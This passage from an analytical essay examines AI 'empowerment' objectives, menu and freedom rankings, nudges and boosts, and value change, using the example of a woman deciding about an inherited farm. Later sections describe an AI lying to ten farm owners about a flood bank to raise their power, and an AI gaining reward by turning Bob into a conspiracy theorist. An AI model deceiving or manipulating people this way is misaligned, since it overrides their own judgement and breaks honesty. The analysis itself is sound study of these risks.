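Even the doubling is measured against a weak baseline, because training by copying made the assistant worse than no training in four of the six rows. Against the untrained model, the gain in the fourth row is only 19%. The results are good evidence that stopping at unpredictable points is a better way to suggest code than the alternatives. But Ellis and colleagues compared the assistants only with one another, not with the simulated programmer working alone, so the results don't establish how much any of them helped.

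### Eighteen programmers

The most relevant evidence here is a small but careful study with people. Eighteen people each got one of two short Python problems, such as tracking a player who walks across a grid with lava on some squares. They worked on it for up to 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers could see which was which. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B without further training, with suggestions capped at twenty tokens, the version of the ordinary assistant that people in the pilot had tended to prefer.

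Afterwards, 14 of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. If they had chosen at random, a result at least this strong would have occurred about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). Eleven (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, but this result isn't significant (p = 0.24). Seventeen said they had to delete less of its work, which was the clearest result.

The records of what they typed fit this. People accepted 8.08% of the empowering assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a relative increase of 31% but an absolute increase of less than two percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.0002 seems to treat every suggestion as an independent trial. Each person saw hundreds of suggestions, and someone who rejects one is likely to reject the next, so the evidence is probably weaker than that.

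The empowering assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333 from the other assistant, and they were about half as long. Multiplying by the acceptance rates gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person for the empowering assistant and 21 for the other. So people preferred the assistant from which they accepted less help. Ellis and colleagues think people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting ones, but people may also just find a quieter assistant less irritating. Comparing the empowering assistant with one that made equally few and equally short suggestions, but ended them at random points, would help to separate the two explanations.

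The experiment's design favours an assistant that leaves more to the user, because participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before either assistant appeared. Many must have known what they wanted to write and mostly had to retype it. Somebody who was stuck might have preferred a long suggestion that made the decision for them. Ellis and colleagues measured what people liked, accepted and deleted, but didn't report whether participants solved more problems with one assistant than the other.

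### What a test of reflection would need

These studies also tested different quantities, so success with one isn't much evidence for another. Du and colleagues rewarded a wide spread of final positions, Myers and colleagues rewarded influence over many later steps, and the code assistant used a rough bound for a single step. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* found in simulations that channel-capacity empowerment and goal-attainment power tended to rise and fall together across random situations. But those two and a third measure agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

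Goal-attainment power is the measure that takes people's mistakes into account, so testing it with real people would be especially useful. Heitzig and Potham left this to later work, planning a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale and checking it empirically. They described tests with human subjects in large, safety-critical settings as "crucially needed".

The larger gap is that participants never had to work out what they wanted, because the games had scores and the programming problems had tests. Each assistant also helped only one person, with nobody else present who might be worse off as a result. None of these studies gave people time or information to help them reflect, or asked them months later whether they still stood by their choices.

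A closer test of the process-based approach would study people facing a real decision, such as whether to change careers. One group would get an AI that recommends an answer, and the other an AI that supplies what they need and waits for them to decide. A year later, researchers would ask both groups whether they endorsed their choice and whether they had changed course. Endorsement alone wouldn't be enough, since people skilfully steered by an AI would probably endorse the result too. Researchers could also give people in the second group the same information in different orders and see whether that changed their decisions.

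*Goal Revelation* proposes another measure, which compares how often people reach the goals they pursue with how often they would reach them by chance. Researchers can estimate both from records of how people use a system, and the gap gives a lower limit on how much power those people have kept. This measure would be easy to apply to programmers, because the tests either pass or fail. For the woman with the farm, the records would contain no goal to check against until she had decided, and by then most of the AI's help would be over.

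## Does counting options avoid judging which options matter?

Counting options still requires judging which ones matter, because somebody has to decide what makes two options different and how much each should count. But there is a good argument that an AI may need a much less precise view of what people value to give them more power than to choose for them.

The woman with the farm has no settled goal for an AI to infer, but whatever she decides, she will probably do better with money, good health, some knowledge of the land and time to spare. Some alignment researchers have concluded that an AI could simply make people more powerful, without a detailed model of human values. They argue that plans have more in common the further ahead they reach. A person who hopes to found a music school in thirty years and one who hopes to restore a marsh both have to stay alive and solvent in the meantime.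 The researchers also argue that people who live for a very long time will probably change their values. An AI that had learned today's values in detail might then hold them to wants they had outgrown, while power would still be useful to them.

Someone who spends $100 on a good dinner ends up with less power than someone who saves it, so an AI that cared only about her long-term power would always tell her to save. Supporters of this view acknowledge the problem and would give the AI a second model, of what people enjoy in the near term, which they expect to be easier to learn. That may be true, but the AI would also have to know how much future power she would give up for a good dinner, which depends on what she values.

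### When more power serves every goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney worked out when the claim about common means holds. He studied whether AI agents would seek power, but his mathematics applies to anyone who picks the best available way to reach their ends. He models ignorance about a person's goals by drawing those goals at random, in a way that favours no outcome and rules out no goal. Then he compares positions by what the person could bring about from each, counting gambles as well as certain outcomes.

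If one position lets the woman do everything another does and more, she is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends what she can do in every direction, she is almost certain to choose it. An AI that pays her tax bill without conditions comes close to the first case, since she can still do whatever she could have done before. Free information fits too, because she could always act as if she hadn't received it. This is an idealization, since she would find it hard to ignore her uncle's letter.

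But Tarsney accepts that real people rarely face choices like these, since most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open. If the AI spends its effort training the woman to farm, the neighbour's offer may lapse in the meantime. He therefore tries a looser comparison that disregards which outcomes a person can bring about and looks only at how wide the range is. One of his examples shows the trouble with it. Put in terms of the farm, the AI can offer one of two schemes:

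| | Works the farm | Goes back to the office | Leases the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A, no choice | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Scheme B, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Scheme B, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

She will take scheme A if she prefers the farm and scheme B if she prefers the office, and somebody who knows nothing about her goals should think these equally likely. Scheme B seems to offer more, because its first choice is the same as scheme A with the farm and the office swapped, and it adds another choice. But the added choice further improves her chance of the office, which helps only the people who would have taken scheme B anyway.

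Tarsney concludes that nobody can always rank a person's options by power without knowing something substantial about her goals. He thinks power is a better guide for agents who have a good chance of getting nearly all of it. Similarly, an AI with vast resources and one person to look after may be able to give her more of everything and so seldom have to compare two partial gains, while an AI with a year's budget would have to do so constantly.

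### Ranking menus by size

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank menus by the freedom they give, without using any information about what the chooser prefers. They proposed three conditions:

- Any two menus with a single option give equal freedom, whatever the options are.
- A menu of two different options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
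- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Together, the conditions allow only one ranking, by the number of options, though each condition seems harmless by itself. Being able only to farm gives the woman as much freedom as being able only to sell. If leasing is added to both, a choice between farming and leasing ties with a choice between selling and leasing. A series of such swaps can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size, so all menus of the same size tie. By the other two conditions, each extra option moves a menu up the ranking.

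Amartya Sen objected that three dreadful options don't give as much freedom as three good ones. If the woman can sell to a swindler, lease to an arsonist or let the roof fall in, she has three options, but it would be odd to call her as free as someone with three decent offers. A defender can answer that Pattanaik and Xu were measuring how much choice she has, not how well she will do. That may be a fair point about the word "freedom", but it doesn't help an AI decide what to supply, because the AI needs to know which menu would be better for her.

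Pattanaik and Xu later explored rankings that take account of the preferences a reasonable person might have. This deals with the arsonist, but someone has to decide who counts as reasonable. Most people would never choose to live as a hermit, and a helper who therefore left out that option would be making an important decision for the few who would.

David Kreps had taken a different approach in 1979. He considered somebody who picks a menu now and an option from it later, and who doesn't yet know what she will want by then. She values each menu by its best option according to each taste she might come to have:

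value of a menu = Σ (weight of a taste × value of the menu's best option by that taste)

Suppose the woman could come to want what a farmer wants or what a manager wants. The farmer values working the land at 10, leasing it at 6 and selling it at 0, while the manager values selling at 10, leasing at 6 and working the land at 0. She can lease in any case. The AI can afford only one of two things: buying the machinery she would need to farm, or paying the neighbour to keep his offer open. If the farmer's taste has a weight of 0.7 and the manager's 0.3, the machinery gives her a menu worth 8.8 and the neighbour's offer gives her one worth 7.2. If the weights are swapped, so are the values. Counting options rates the two menus equally under either set of weights, because each menu has two options.

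In Kreps's theory, the person chooses a menu for her own later self, so the weights on her possible future tastes are her own. An AI choosing a menu for her would need those weights too, but couldn't learn them by watching her choose menus. Doubling the weight on the farmer's taste has the same effect on her choices as doubling every value the farmer assigns, so an observer can't tell whether she thinks she will probably want to farm, or thinks it unlikely but would mind very much if she couldn't.

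Counting is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose there is one possible taste for each possible option, only that option satisfies it, and all the tastes have equal weight. A menu's value then depends only on how many options it has. So an AI that ranks menus by size is still using weights and setting them equal.

### The weights in the machine objectives

The machine objectives contain the same assumption. In goal-attainment power, it comes from Heitzig and Potham's neutrality condition, which gives all goals equal weight. If the chance of attaining each goal enters the sum inside that measure linearly, the sum is Kreps's formula with equal weights.

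For effective empowerment, the assumption enters through a theorem. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* links the measure to how well people do by their own standards. Suppose that a person gets some reward in each state of the world, and that the AI doesn't know which states reward her. As in the example of the menu, β measures how reliably she chooses. When the measure looks far enough ahead,

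√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e is about 2.72. The average is over everything she might want, so an AI that increases her effective empowerment raises the minimum that this average can be.

One of the proof's two assumptions about her and her world is that every way of spreading a fixed amount of reward over the states is equally likely. Under this assumption, before the AI learns anything about her, whether the lower gate is open is as likely to matter to her as whether her sister is alive. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for other distributions, but then generally needs a correction term to favour the states that people are more likely to want. Writing down that term would mean writing down a view of what people value.

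The other assumption is that, given enough time, she can reach any state. This rules out irreversible decisions, and the proof uses it to make her distant future independent of where she is now. The assumption suits a game in which the kitchen resets after every round, but it suits the farm less well, since she can't get the land back once a developer has built forty houses on it.

Even with both assumptions, the theorem concerns an average over possible people. Suppose an AI improves the woman's chances for nine of the ten things she might want and ruins the tenth. The average may go up, but she is worse off if she wanted the tenth. The theorem also gives only a minimum for this average, so the average can fall while the minimum rises. The theorem still shows that empowerment isn't an arbitrary thing to maximize. The result holds because the prior, meaning the probabilities the AI starts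 with, treats every state alike.

### One car in three colours

Treating states alike requires somebody to decide what the states are. Suppose the woman needs to get into town. If she can choose between a train and a car, and each choice works reliably, her channel-capacity empowerment is 1 bit. If there is no train but she can choose a red, blue or white car, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Given the choice between paying for a rail link and buying two more cars in different colours, an AI maximizing her empowerment would buy the cars.

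Pattanaik and Xu raised a case like this as a difficulty for their own third condition. Their first condition implies that having only a train gives as much freedom as having only a blue car. The third condition then implies that the two options still give equal freedom when a red car is added to each, although a train and a red car seem to give much more choice than a blue car and a red one.

If the designers leave colour out of the description of the world, the three cars count as one. But that assumes colour doesn't matter, which is wrong for someone who wants a white car for her wedding. The designers could also score how different the options are and give her credit for variety. The variance shortcut that Du and colleagues used measures variety by physical distance, which made sense for a spacecraft looking for somewhere to land. Distance is a poor guide to what matters on a farm. Two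 fields may have the same size, soil and drainage, and differ only in that her uncle scattered his wife's ashes on one of them.

A more detailed description of the world doesn't solve the problem either. If the AI records everything, then moving a teaspoon produces a new state of the world, and nearly all the changes a person can make are about that trivial. The AI still needs some account of which differences matter, and no amount of detail will supply it.

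### When a couple has a child

Myers and colleagues give a counterexample to their own objective of maximizing empowerment. A couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. They think the main risk of the objective may be that it conflicts with what a person wants, especially when pursuing one goal limits her ability to pursue others.

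Suppose, with invented numbers, that the couple could choose from 32 trips before the birth and 4 afterwards. If the state of the world consists only of where they spend August, having the child lowers their score by 3 bits. A child also opens up many things the couple couldn't do before, as a supporter of the objective can point out, and if the description covered family life in as much detail as travel, the child might well raise their score. But whether the objective counted having children as good for people would then depend on how much detail the designers gave each subject.

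People make promises, such as marriages, religious vows and ten-year leases, partly to put some choices out of reach. Suppose the woman decides to let the fields to the neighbour's daughter for ten years. The daughter will plant an orchard only if she knows she will be there when it bears fruit. An AI trying to protect the woman's options might offer to buy out the lease whenever the woman liked. This would forbid nothing, but even if the woman never meant to use the offer, the daughter might hear of it and decide not to plant.

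Heitzig and Potham do give their robot a reason to let people close off options. If it never obeyed an irreversible order, nobody could reach any goal that required one. They consider a person who wants the robot to do either A or B, and who says the wrong thing one time in ten. The robot promises beforehand to obey once she has given the same order a certain number of times in a row, and if she contradicts herself they start again. Each step of waiting costs her a little, with a discount factor of 0.99. By their formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is:

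| What the robot does | Discounted chance |
|---|---|
| Obeys at once | 0.891 |
| Asks her to confirm once | 0.964 |
| Asks her to confirm twice | 0.958 |

So the robot asks once and then does it, much as a good solicitor would before a sale. An AI that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity doesn't account for mistakes.

This result depends on the robot caring only about her power at the moment it sets the rule. Heitzig and Potham point out that once it obeys an irreversible order, she can no longer change her mind, so delaying keeps her in charge for longer. A robot that also cares about her power next year therefore has some reason to delay. The model also treats second thoughts as corrections of a slip, but a bride's second thoughts the night before her wedding may be nerves, and she may have asked her friends not to let her act on them.

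The robot also has a reason to bind itself, since people can plan better if they know how it will behave. In the case of the woman and her tenant, the daughter can likewise plan for an orchard because the woman has bound herself. This reduces the woman's power and increases the daughter's, but the woman may not see having less power as a loss that somebody else's gain has to outweigh, since she wanted to be a person who keeps a promise like that.

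### Counting goals instead of options

An objective that counts goals can handle some of these cases better than one that counts options. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, so "get into town" can cover arriving by train and arriving in a car of any colour. If that is the goal, a choice of more car colours adds nothing. A vow can also be part of a goal if the state of the world includes a record of the past. For example, "she has kept the farm in the family for ten years" is a set of states, and a binding promise may make her more likely to reach one of them.

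Defining power in terms of goals also rules out a way to score well without helping anyone get what they want. Critics of channel-capacity empowerment have imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that scrambles her actions and uses the result to determine the future of the universe. Her actions would have great influence, but she would not know how to get anything she wanted. Suppose the box has eight unmarked buttons, each of which reliably leads to a different future. Her channel capacity is 3 bits. Since she can only guess, she has a one-in-eight chance of reaching any particular future, and her goal-attainment power is 0 bits if chances count in simple proportion and −3 bits at the setting that Heitzig and Potham recommend.

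But somebody has to write the list of goals, and the neutrality condition gives each item on it the same weight. So a list with many variations of one goal, which Heitzig and Potham warn about, favours that goal. The choice between signing the lease for the woman and waiting for her to decide shows how much this can matter. Keep the invented chances from before, and suppose that four farmers would like to rent the fields, that she can pick any of them in either case, and that the list of goals has a separate entry for each. At the recommended setting, the scores are:

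| | One goal for leasing | Four goals, one for each tenant |
|---|---|---|
| AI signs the lease | −0.13 bits | 1.86 bits |
| AI supplies and waits | 0.41 bits | 1.70 bits |

Nothing about the woman or the farm has changed, and she may not care which of the four she gets. But the AI now prefers to sign, because most entries on its list are versions of leasing.

This is why Heitzig and Potham, in an appendix, drop the separate list and count every single state as a possible goal. If the possible states form a branching tree, the AI can calculate her power from the end of the tree backwards:

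2^(power now) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ (chance of reaching a next state if she aims for it)^ζ × 2^(power there)

The 1 stands for the state she is already in, and γ and ζ mean the same as before. This formula is convenient to compute, and it removes one opportunity to distort the result. But it again scores a choice of three car colours above a choice between a train and a car. If she reaches whatever she aims for and there is no discounting, the choice between a train and a car scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because there are two states to reach and one that she is in. The choice of colours scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The designers no longer write a list of goals, but they still decide how finely to describe the world, and that decision now determines which options count separately.

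An objective that counts every state will also tend to treat a promise as a loss, because there is one way to keep a promise and usually many ways to break it. Suppose the woman can sell the farm at the end of each of the next three years, and we count no states after a sale. There are seven possible states: where she is now, still on the farm after one, two or three years, or sold after one, two or three years. Her power is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If she binds herself to stay, only four states remain and her power falls to 2 bits.

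### Learning the weights

If equal weights cause the trouble, the obvious fix is to make them unequal, and Heitzig and Potham suggest two ways to do this. One is to take the list of goals from a large language model, which would leave out trivial goals such as those involving teaspoons. But that list would also be a model of preferences, at the level of a population. People write a lot about money and romance and little about contemplative prayer, so someone with unusual aims would get a list that reflects other people's aims.

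They also suggest that the AI could start with a prior over the woman's possible goals and update it as it learns about her. Instead of a plain sum over goals, it would use an average weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is. They see this as a middle ground between their approach and assistance games, in which an AI starts out uncertain about a person's goals and learns them from what the person does. They add that designers could adjust how fast the AI learns and forgets, placing it anywhere between only empowering people and only assisting them with what it thinks they want.

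With one goal for leasing, and farming and selling equally likely otherwise, such an AI would sign the lease if it thought the chance that she wanted to lease was above about 56%, and wait if it was below that. If the chances counted in simple proportion, the threshold would be about 77%. Either way, the AI would be acting on an estimate of what she wanted.

So this last step brings back a model of her preferences, though not necessarily her *idealized* ones. The AI estimates which goals she has and doesn't have to predict what she would conclude after ten years of reflection. This avoids much of the difficulty of deciding which version of her should count. But the AI can learn little about her goals while she is undecided. If she walks the fields every morning in May, the AI may give farming more weight, even though she walks there because she can't make up her mind.

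Designers could limit how far the weights may move. If no goal could have a weight above one half, the AI in this example would always wait. Such a cap seems sensible, but it disadvantages people who really have decided. The right level depends on how bad it is for the AI to act on a wrong guess compared with leaving someone to do the task herself. People disagree about that, and they would probably set the cap lower for decisions about a marriage than for decisions about a printer.

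The woman could also supply some of the judgement. Even if she has no idea whether she wants to farm, she may be able to say that all four tenants are the same to her, that the house matters more than the fields, and that she would like to be able to make a promise without the AI offering her a way out of it. These answers would correct most of the errors in the examples above, and they are much easier for her to give than a decision about the farm. They won't always be right. She may think the tenants are interchangeable until she hears that one plans to drain the pond, so the AI would have to keep telling her about differences she might care about and asking again. An AI that serves a million people through one objective can't easily do this for each of them before it starts, so most of them will start with whatever weights the designers chose.

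## Does deciding what to supply amount to deciding the outcome?

Even if the woman with the farm sets her own weights, she does so after the AI has told her about the tenants and the pond, and the AI decided what to tell her and when. Critics of the process-based approach can turn this into an argument that leaving the choice to her makes no real difference:

1. What a person concludes depends on what she sees and in what order.
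2. An AI that helps her has to show her something first, and can't show her everything.
3. The AI can predict what she would conclude from each thing it could supply.
4. Anyone who picks one supply over another, knowing where each leads, chooses where it leads.
5. So an AI that chooses the supply chooses her conclusion.

If this is right, the AI that pays for her year on the farm decides the outcome as much as the AI that signs the lease, but takes longer to do so. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject a premise or show that one holds only in part.

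### How much the presentation matters

Much of the evidence that presentation affects people's choices comes from ordinary paperwork, such as retirement savings forms. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes employers who changed what happens when a new employee doesn't return the form. Initial enrollment was 49% when employees had to return the form to join the plan, and 86% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. Most of those who joined by default also kept the default contribution rate of 3%, which fewer than 1% of earlier employees had chosen.

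Drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between cheaper car insurance without a full right to sue and more expensive insurance with it. About 20% took the full right in New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, and 75% took it in Pennsylvania, where the more expensive one was. Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Thaler, an economist, see no reason to think that people in the two states want different things.

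These effects are large but limited. If the two groups of employees were alike, and nobody enrolled only when it took effort, the default determined what 37 in every 100 people did, and the other 63 would have done the same thing either way. Sunstein and Thaler also accept that no presentation is likely to get people to save 99% of their income. An employee who doesn't enroll because he lost a form didn't reach that outcome by thinking about retirement. The woman will think about the farm for a year, so defaults are weak evidence about her.

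Their medical example is closer to her case. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 in 100 people are alive five years later than if they hear that 10 in 100 are dead. Doctors respond to the wording too, although they work with such figures.

So what the AI supplies does affect the outcome, but how much depends on the question. Whatever order the AI chooses, the woman will not want to lose the farm over an unpaid tax bill. But a good letter at the right moment could matter a lot to whether she decides to farm it. The argument therefore applies to decisions where careful reflection can lead to more than one answer, which are also those where different idealization procedures give different answers.

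### No neutral way to arrange the food

Sunstein and Thaler ask how the director of a cafeteria should arrange the food, given that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could choose the order she thinks is best for them, choose at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. People who dislike paternalism would favour the last option, but if customers' choices depend on the order, there may be nothing they would choose "on their own".

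Making people choose without a default doesn't avoid the problem either. Some employees would rather not decide, so an employer who requires them to is overruling that preference. The requirement also affects enrollment. Employees who had to choose enrolled more often than those who had to opt in, and less often than those who joined automatically.

Influencing people's choices is unavoidable, but choosing the influence for its result is not. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that a form of paternalism is unavoidable, yet they define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices for their own good. A director who arranges the food by lottery affects what people eat without attempting this. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would favour a lottery, which is fair when the options include fruit and cake, because almost everyone agrees which is healthier. In the woman's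 case, nobody knows which order is better for her.

### A billion menus with the same score

An objective that measures people's power might seem to give the AI a better reason than chance for what it supplies. Suppose that the woman could pursue any of 100 ends, from growing barley to opening a music school, and that the AI will put six of them on a menu. Six is about the best length for a flat list under Heitzig and Potham's formula, at the settings in the earlier example. The number of possible menus is

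100! / (6! × 94!) = 1,192,052,400

Goal-attainment power depends only on how reachable the ends are, not on what they are. If she could find every end on a menu equally easily, all 1,192,052,400 menus would score 1.09 bits, so the choice among them has to be made on some basis other than the objective.

In Heitzig and Potham's design, the AI would pick the menu at random, because it takes actions with equal scores equally often. Each end would then appear on 6% of the menus. Narrowing 100 ends to one takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The woman makes the final decision, but the random menu accounts for most of the narrowing, log₂ (100/6) or 4.06 bits, and her choice among six accounts for the other 2.58.

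Exact ties would be rare, which makes the problem worse. Some ends would leave her able to do more afterwards, and an AI that also counts her power in later years would offer those more often. It would tend to offer a music school that she could sell ahead of a vow of silence. The AI would be steering her towards ends that keep other ends open, without having any view about music or silence.

The AI could ask a series of either-or questions, each of which narrows the field, instead of using a flat list. Under the same model of her mistakes, without discounting, the best number of questions is five, which lead to 32 ends and score 1.92 bits. This menu is better than the flat list, but it still leaves out 68 ends, and the AI decides which ends to set against each other in each question.

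### How well the AI can predict her

Choosing a menu isn't choosing a conclusion if the AI has no idea which conclusion will follow. Suppose the AI can show the woman the accounts first or let her spend a week on the farm in May first. Channel-capacity empowerment gives a way to measure its hold over her, if we treat the AI's choice of order as the action and her decision as the state of the world:

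| What happens after each order | The AI's influence over her decision |
|---|---|
| She certainly sells after the accounts and certainly keeps the farm after May | 1 bit |
| The same, but the prediction fails one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| 60% chance that she sells after the accounts, 45% after May | 0.016 bits |

In the top row, the AI's choice fully determines the outcome. In the bottom row, she is more likely to sell if she sees the accounts first, but you would learn almost nothing about what she will do from the order alone. Friends who give advice are probably near the bottom row. We don't know how close a very capable AI could get to the top row. It might model her well and still not foresee a wet August or what her cousin says at Christmas.

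But an AI that can only weakly predict what one person will choose can still accurately predict how many people in a large group will choose it. If a million people inherited farms and the AI showed all of them the accounts first, about 600,000 would sell, compared with 450,000 if they all started with May. The AI couldn't name any of the extra 150,000 sellers, but it could be confident of the total to within a couple of thousand. So an AI that serves a whole population determines a good deal of the overall outcome when it chooses the order.

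### Foreseeing and aiming

Even if the AI predicts the woman perfectly, it doesn't follow that the AI chooses her conclusion in the sense that matters most. A biology teacher may know that one of her pupils will lose his faith when the class reaches evolution. She teaches it because it is on the syllabus, and she would still teach it if it were going to strengthen his faith. She knowingly brings about his change of mind, but it would be odd to say she chose what he would believe.

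If the lesson has no effect, a teacher who wants to end the boy's faith will try something else, and she won't. Similarly, an AI that wants the woman to keep the farm will show her the uncle's letter when she starts to waver in October. An AI that showed her the farm first because the accounts weren't ready will do nothing in October, and she may change her mind. The first AI has a kind of control over her decision that the second lacks, even if both predicted the same outcome in May.

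Researchers haven't settled how to judge influence that nobody intends. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question for cases where a system misleads people though no human intended it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

The teacher's defence also works less well for an AI. She follows a syllabus that someone else wrote for other reasons. An AI that knows where both orders lead, and has no other reason to prefer one, can't point to anything like that. It could still make the woman's conclusion depend less on the order, for instance by telling her what she would probably have thought if she had started at the other end. If it could easily do this and doesn't, it seems to bear some responsibility for what she concludes, though less than if it had aimed at that result.

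### Choices that change the chooser

So far the AI has affected what the woman knew, while her wants have stayed fairly fixed. But a year on the farm may change what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, and it also changes what matters to her. Paul's best-known example is someone deciding whether to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it are delighted, but they now judge it by what vampires care about. Having a child is a more ordinary case.

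Paul suggests that someone can choose such an experience to find out who she will become. This seems a good reason for the woman to spend a year on the farm, but an AI that already knows who she will become can't have that reason for offering her the year.

An AI could also change people's values without trying to. Image classifiers work well on pictures like those they were trained on, but can fail badly on unusual pictures or ones slightly altered to fool them. Some alignment researchers suspect that human values are similar, and guide people well only in situations like those they are used to. If so, an AI might give people so much power so fast that their moral thinking can't keep up. It might offer pleasures that some part of them can't resist. If people asked it for the best arguments about how to live, it might find wrong but extremely persuasive ones, because a search for whatever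 convinces people finds those as well.

Others reply that people can notice when a situation is strange and slow down to think. People's gut reactions also check their theories, as when someone recoils from their own grand argument for killing a class of people. These checks have often worked against human persuaders, but they sometimes fail, as in cults.

A more basic reply is that a person's values, unlike a classifier's judgment that a picture shows a cat, can't be checked against an outside answer, so nobody can say that the AI has corrupted them. This has some force against anyone who claims to judge "corruption" without a standard. But most people would want to be able to say that something went wrong if a persuasive AI talked them into hating their children, and for that they need some view of which changes count as growth.

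### Which self should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually train an AI to maximize a reward function, a rule that gives each event a score, and assume that the person's rule never changes. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a different rule for each state of mind, and let the AI's actions change that state. The same event can then get different scores, so the designers have to decide which one counts.

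In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the AI scores each step by Bob's view at the time, three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps the AI does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. They also prove a more general result for people who have two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If the changed person would on average give higher scores than the original person ever could, an AI that looks far enough ahead will change them.

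They compared eight ways of deciding whose scores count and found a weakness in each:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for everything that happened | The AI can ignore all objections from earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds people to old wants, or leads them into a life they come to hate |
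| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must leave their development as it would have been | The AI often can't do anything |
| Myopic reward | The person's at this step, and the AI looks no further | The AI is less capable, and still offers clickbait |
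| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the AI may lead people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Sometimes only doing nothing passes |

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows what can go wrong if a person's starting self decides. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI could motivate him to become one, but he will hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would keep encouraging him to be a poet even after it made him miserable. The table lists Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, under privileged reward.

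Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics doesn't show which influence is bad. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories the AI gives Bob piano lessons, which he dreads until the first one and then loves. The numbers could be the same, but many people would now want the AI to go ahead. So whoever writes the objective has to bring in a judgement about pianos and conspiracy theories from outside the mathematics.

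Unambiguous desirability comes closest to the process-based approach, and it resembles Turner's non-obstruction test. If the AI does nothing, the woman might sell the farm for half its value on the night of the funeral. Whether she became a farmer or a manager, she would prefer the AI's help in either order to no help, so both orders pass the test. But as a farmer she would prefer the order that made her a farmer, and as a manager she would prefer the other, so the test can justify helping her but can't determine which order to use.

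Carroll and colleagues still think AI systems may be able to help people whose wants change, because humans do this all the time in ways that others find acceptable, without a theory of which self should judge. The analogy is encouraging, but people mostly can't foresee what those they help will become.

### When false beliefs would give people more power

An empowerment objective doesn't score how pleased the woman is, so the AI gains nothing by making her want things that are easy to supply. This avoids one fault in Carroll and colleagues' table. But the AI does gain by making her more able to reach her goals, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that false beliefs can do that. Their AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour when accurate expectations would leave them able to achieve less.

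Suppose ten farms along a river need a shared flood bank, which will hold only if all ten owners pay. Each would pay if she expected the others to, but expects that they won't. An AI tells every owner that the other nine have already agreed. They all pay, the bank holds, and all ten can do things with their land that they couldn't do before. In other cases, each owner would do better by not paying even when the rest pay, and the AI would have to keep deceiving them.

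The objective allows this because it scores whether people would reach their goals, given the AI's model of what they expect and do, but not whether their expectations are true. Heitzig and Potham list manipulation of people's beliefs among the possible effects in both their 2025 and 2026 versions. They comment that it isn't clear whether to consider such effects undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. Someone who values the process-based approach because it leaves people to think for themselves has a clear reason to consider them undesirable, since the ten owners never decided to trust one another.

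Heitzig and Potham suggest fixing this by lowering the AI's reward as the gap widens between what people believe others will do and what the AI predicts. This would discourage the lie about the flood bank and encourage the AI to share its predictions. But a large enough gain in power could outweigh the penalty unless the designers make it very high. The penalty also covers only beliefs about what other people will do, so the AI could still mislead the woman about her soil. It could also lead her to a conclusion by carefully selecting which truths to tell her, which is the main worry about an AI deciding what to supply.

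### Teaching people to do without the AI

One way to reduce steering is to supply skills. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast *nudges*, such as automatic enrolment, with *boosts*. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, and typically works because they are inattentive or put things off. A boost improves people's ability to choose, and they can turn it down. In one study they describe, a computer tutorial taught people to turn probabilities into counts, such as "4 out of every 100", and the skill had not faded after 15 weeks. In another, small-business owners learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to write a note whenever they moved money between them. This improved their bookkeeping more than a standard accounting course did.

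A woman who can turn "90 in 100 live" into "10 in 100 die" no longer depends on which version the AI gives her. She can also check descriptions the AI has never seen. But the AI still chooses which skills to teach, and lessons in farm bookkeeping make farming easier while lessons in running meetings make the promotion easier.

Some boosts also come close to changing what people want. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's boosts include exercises that make people feel more connected to their future selves. In one, people interacted with computer-aged pictures of themselves and were then more willing to wait for money. They may have gained an ability, or they may have come to care more about their old age.

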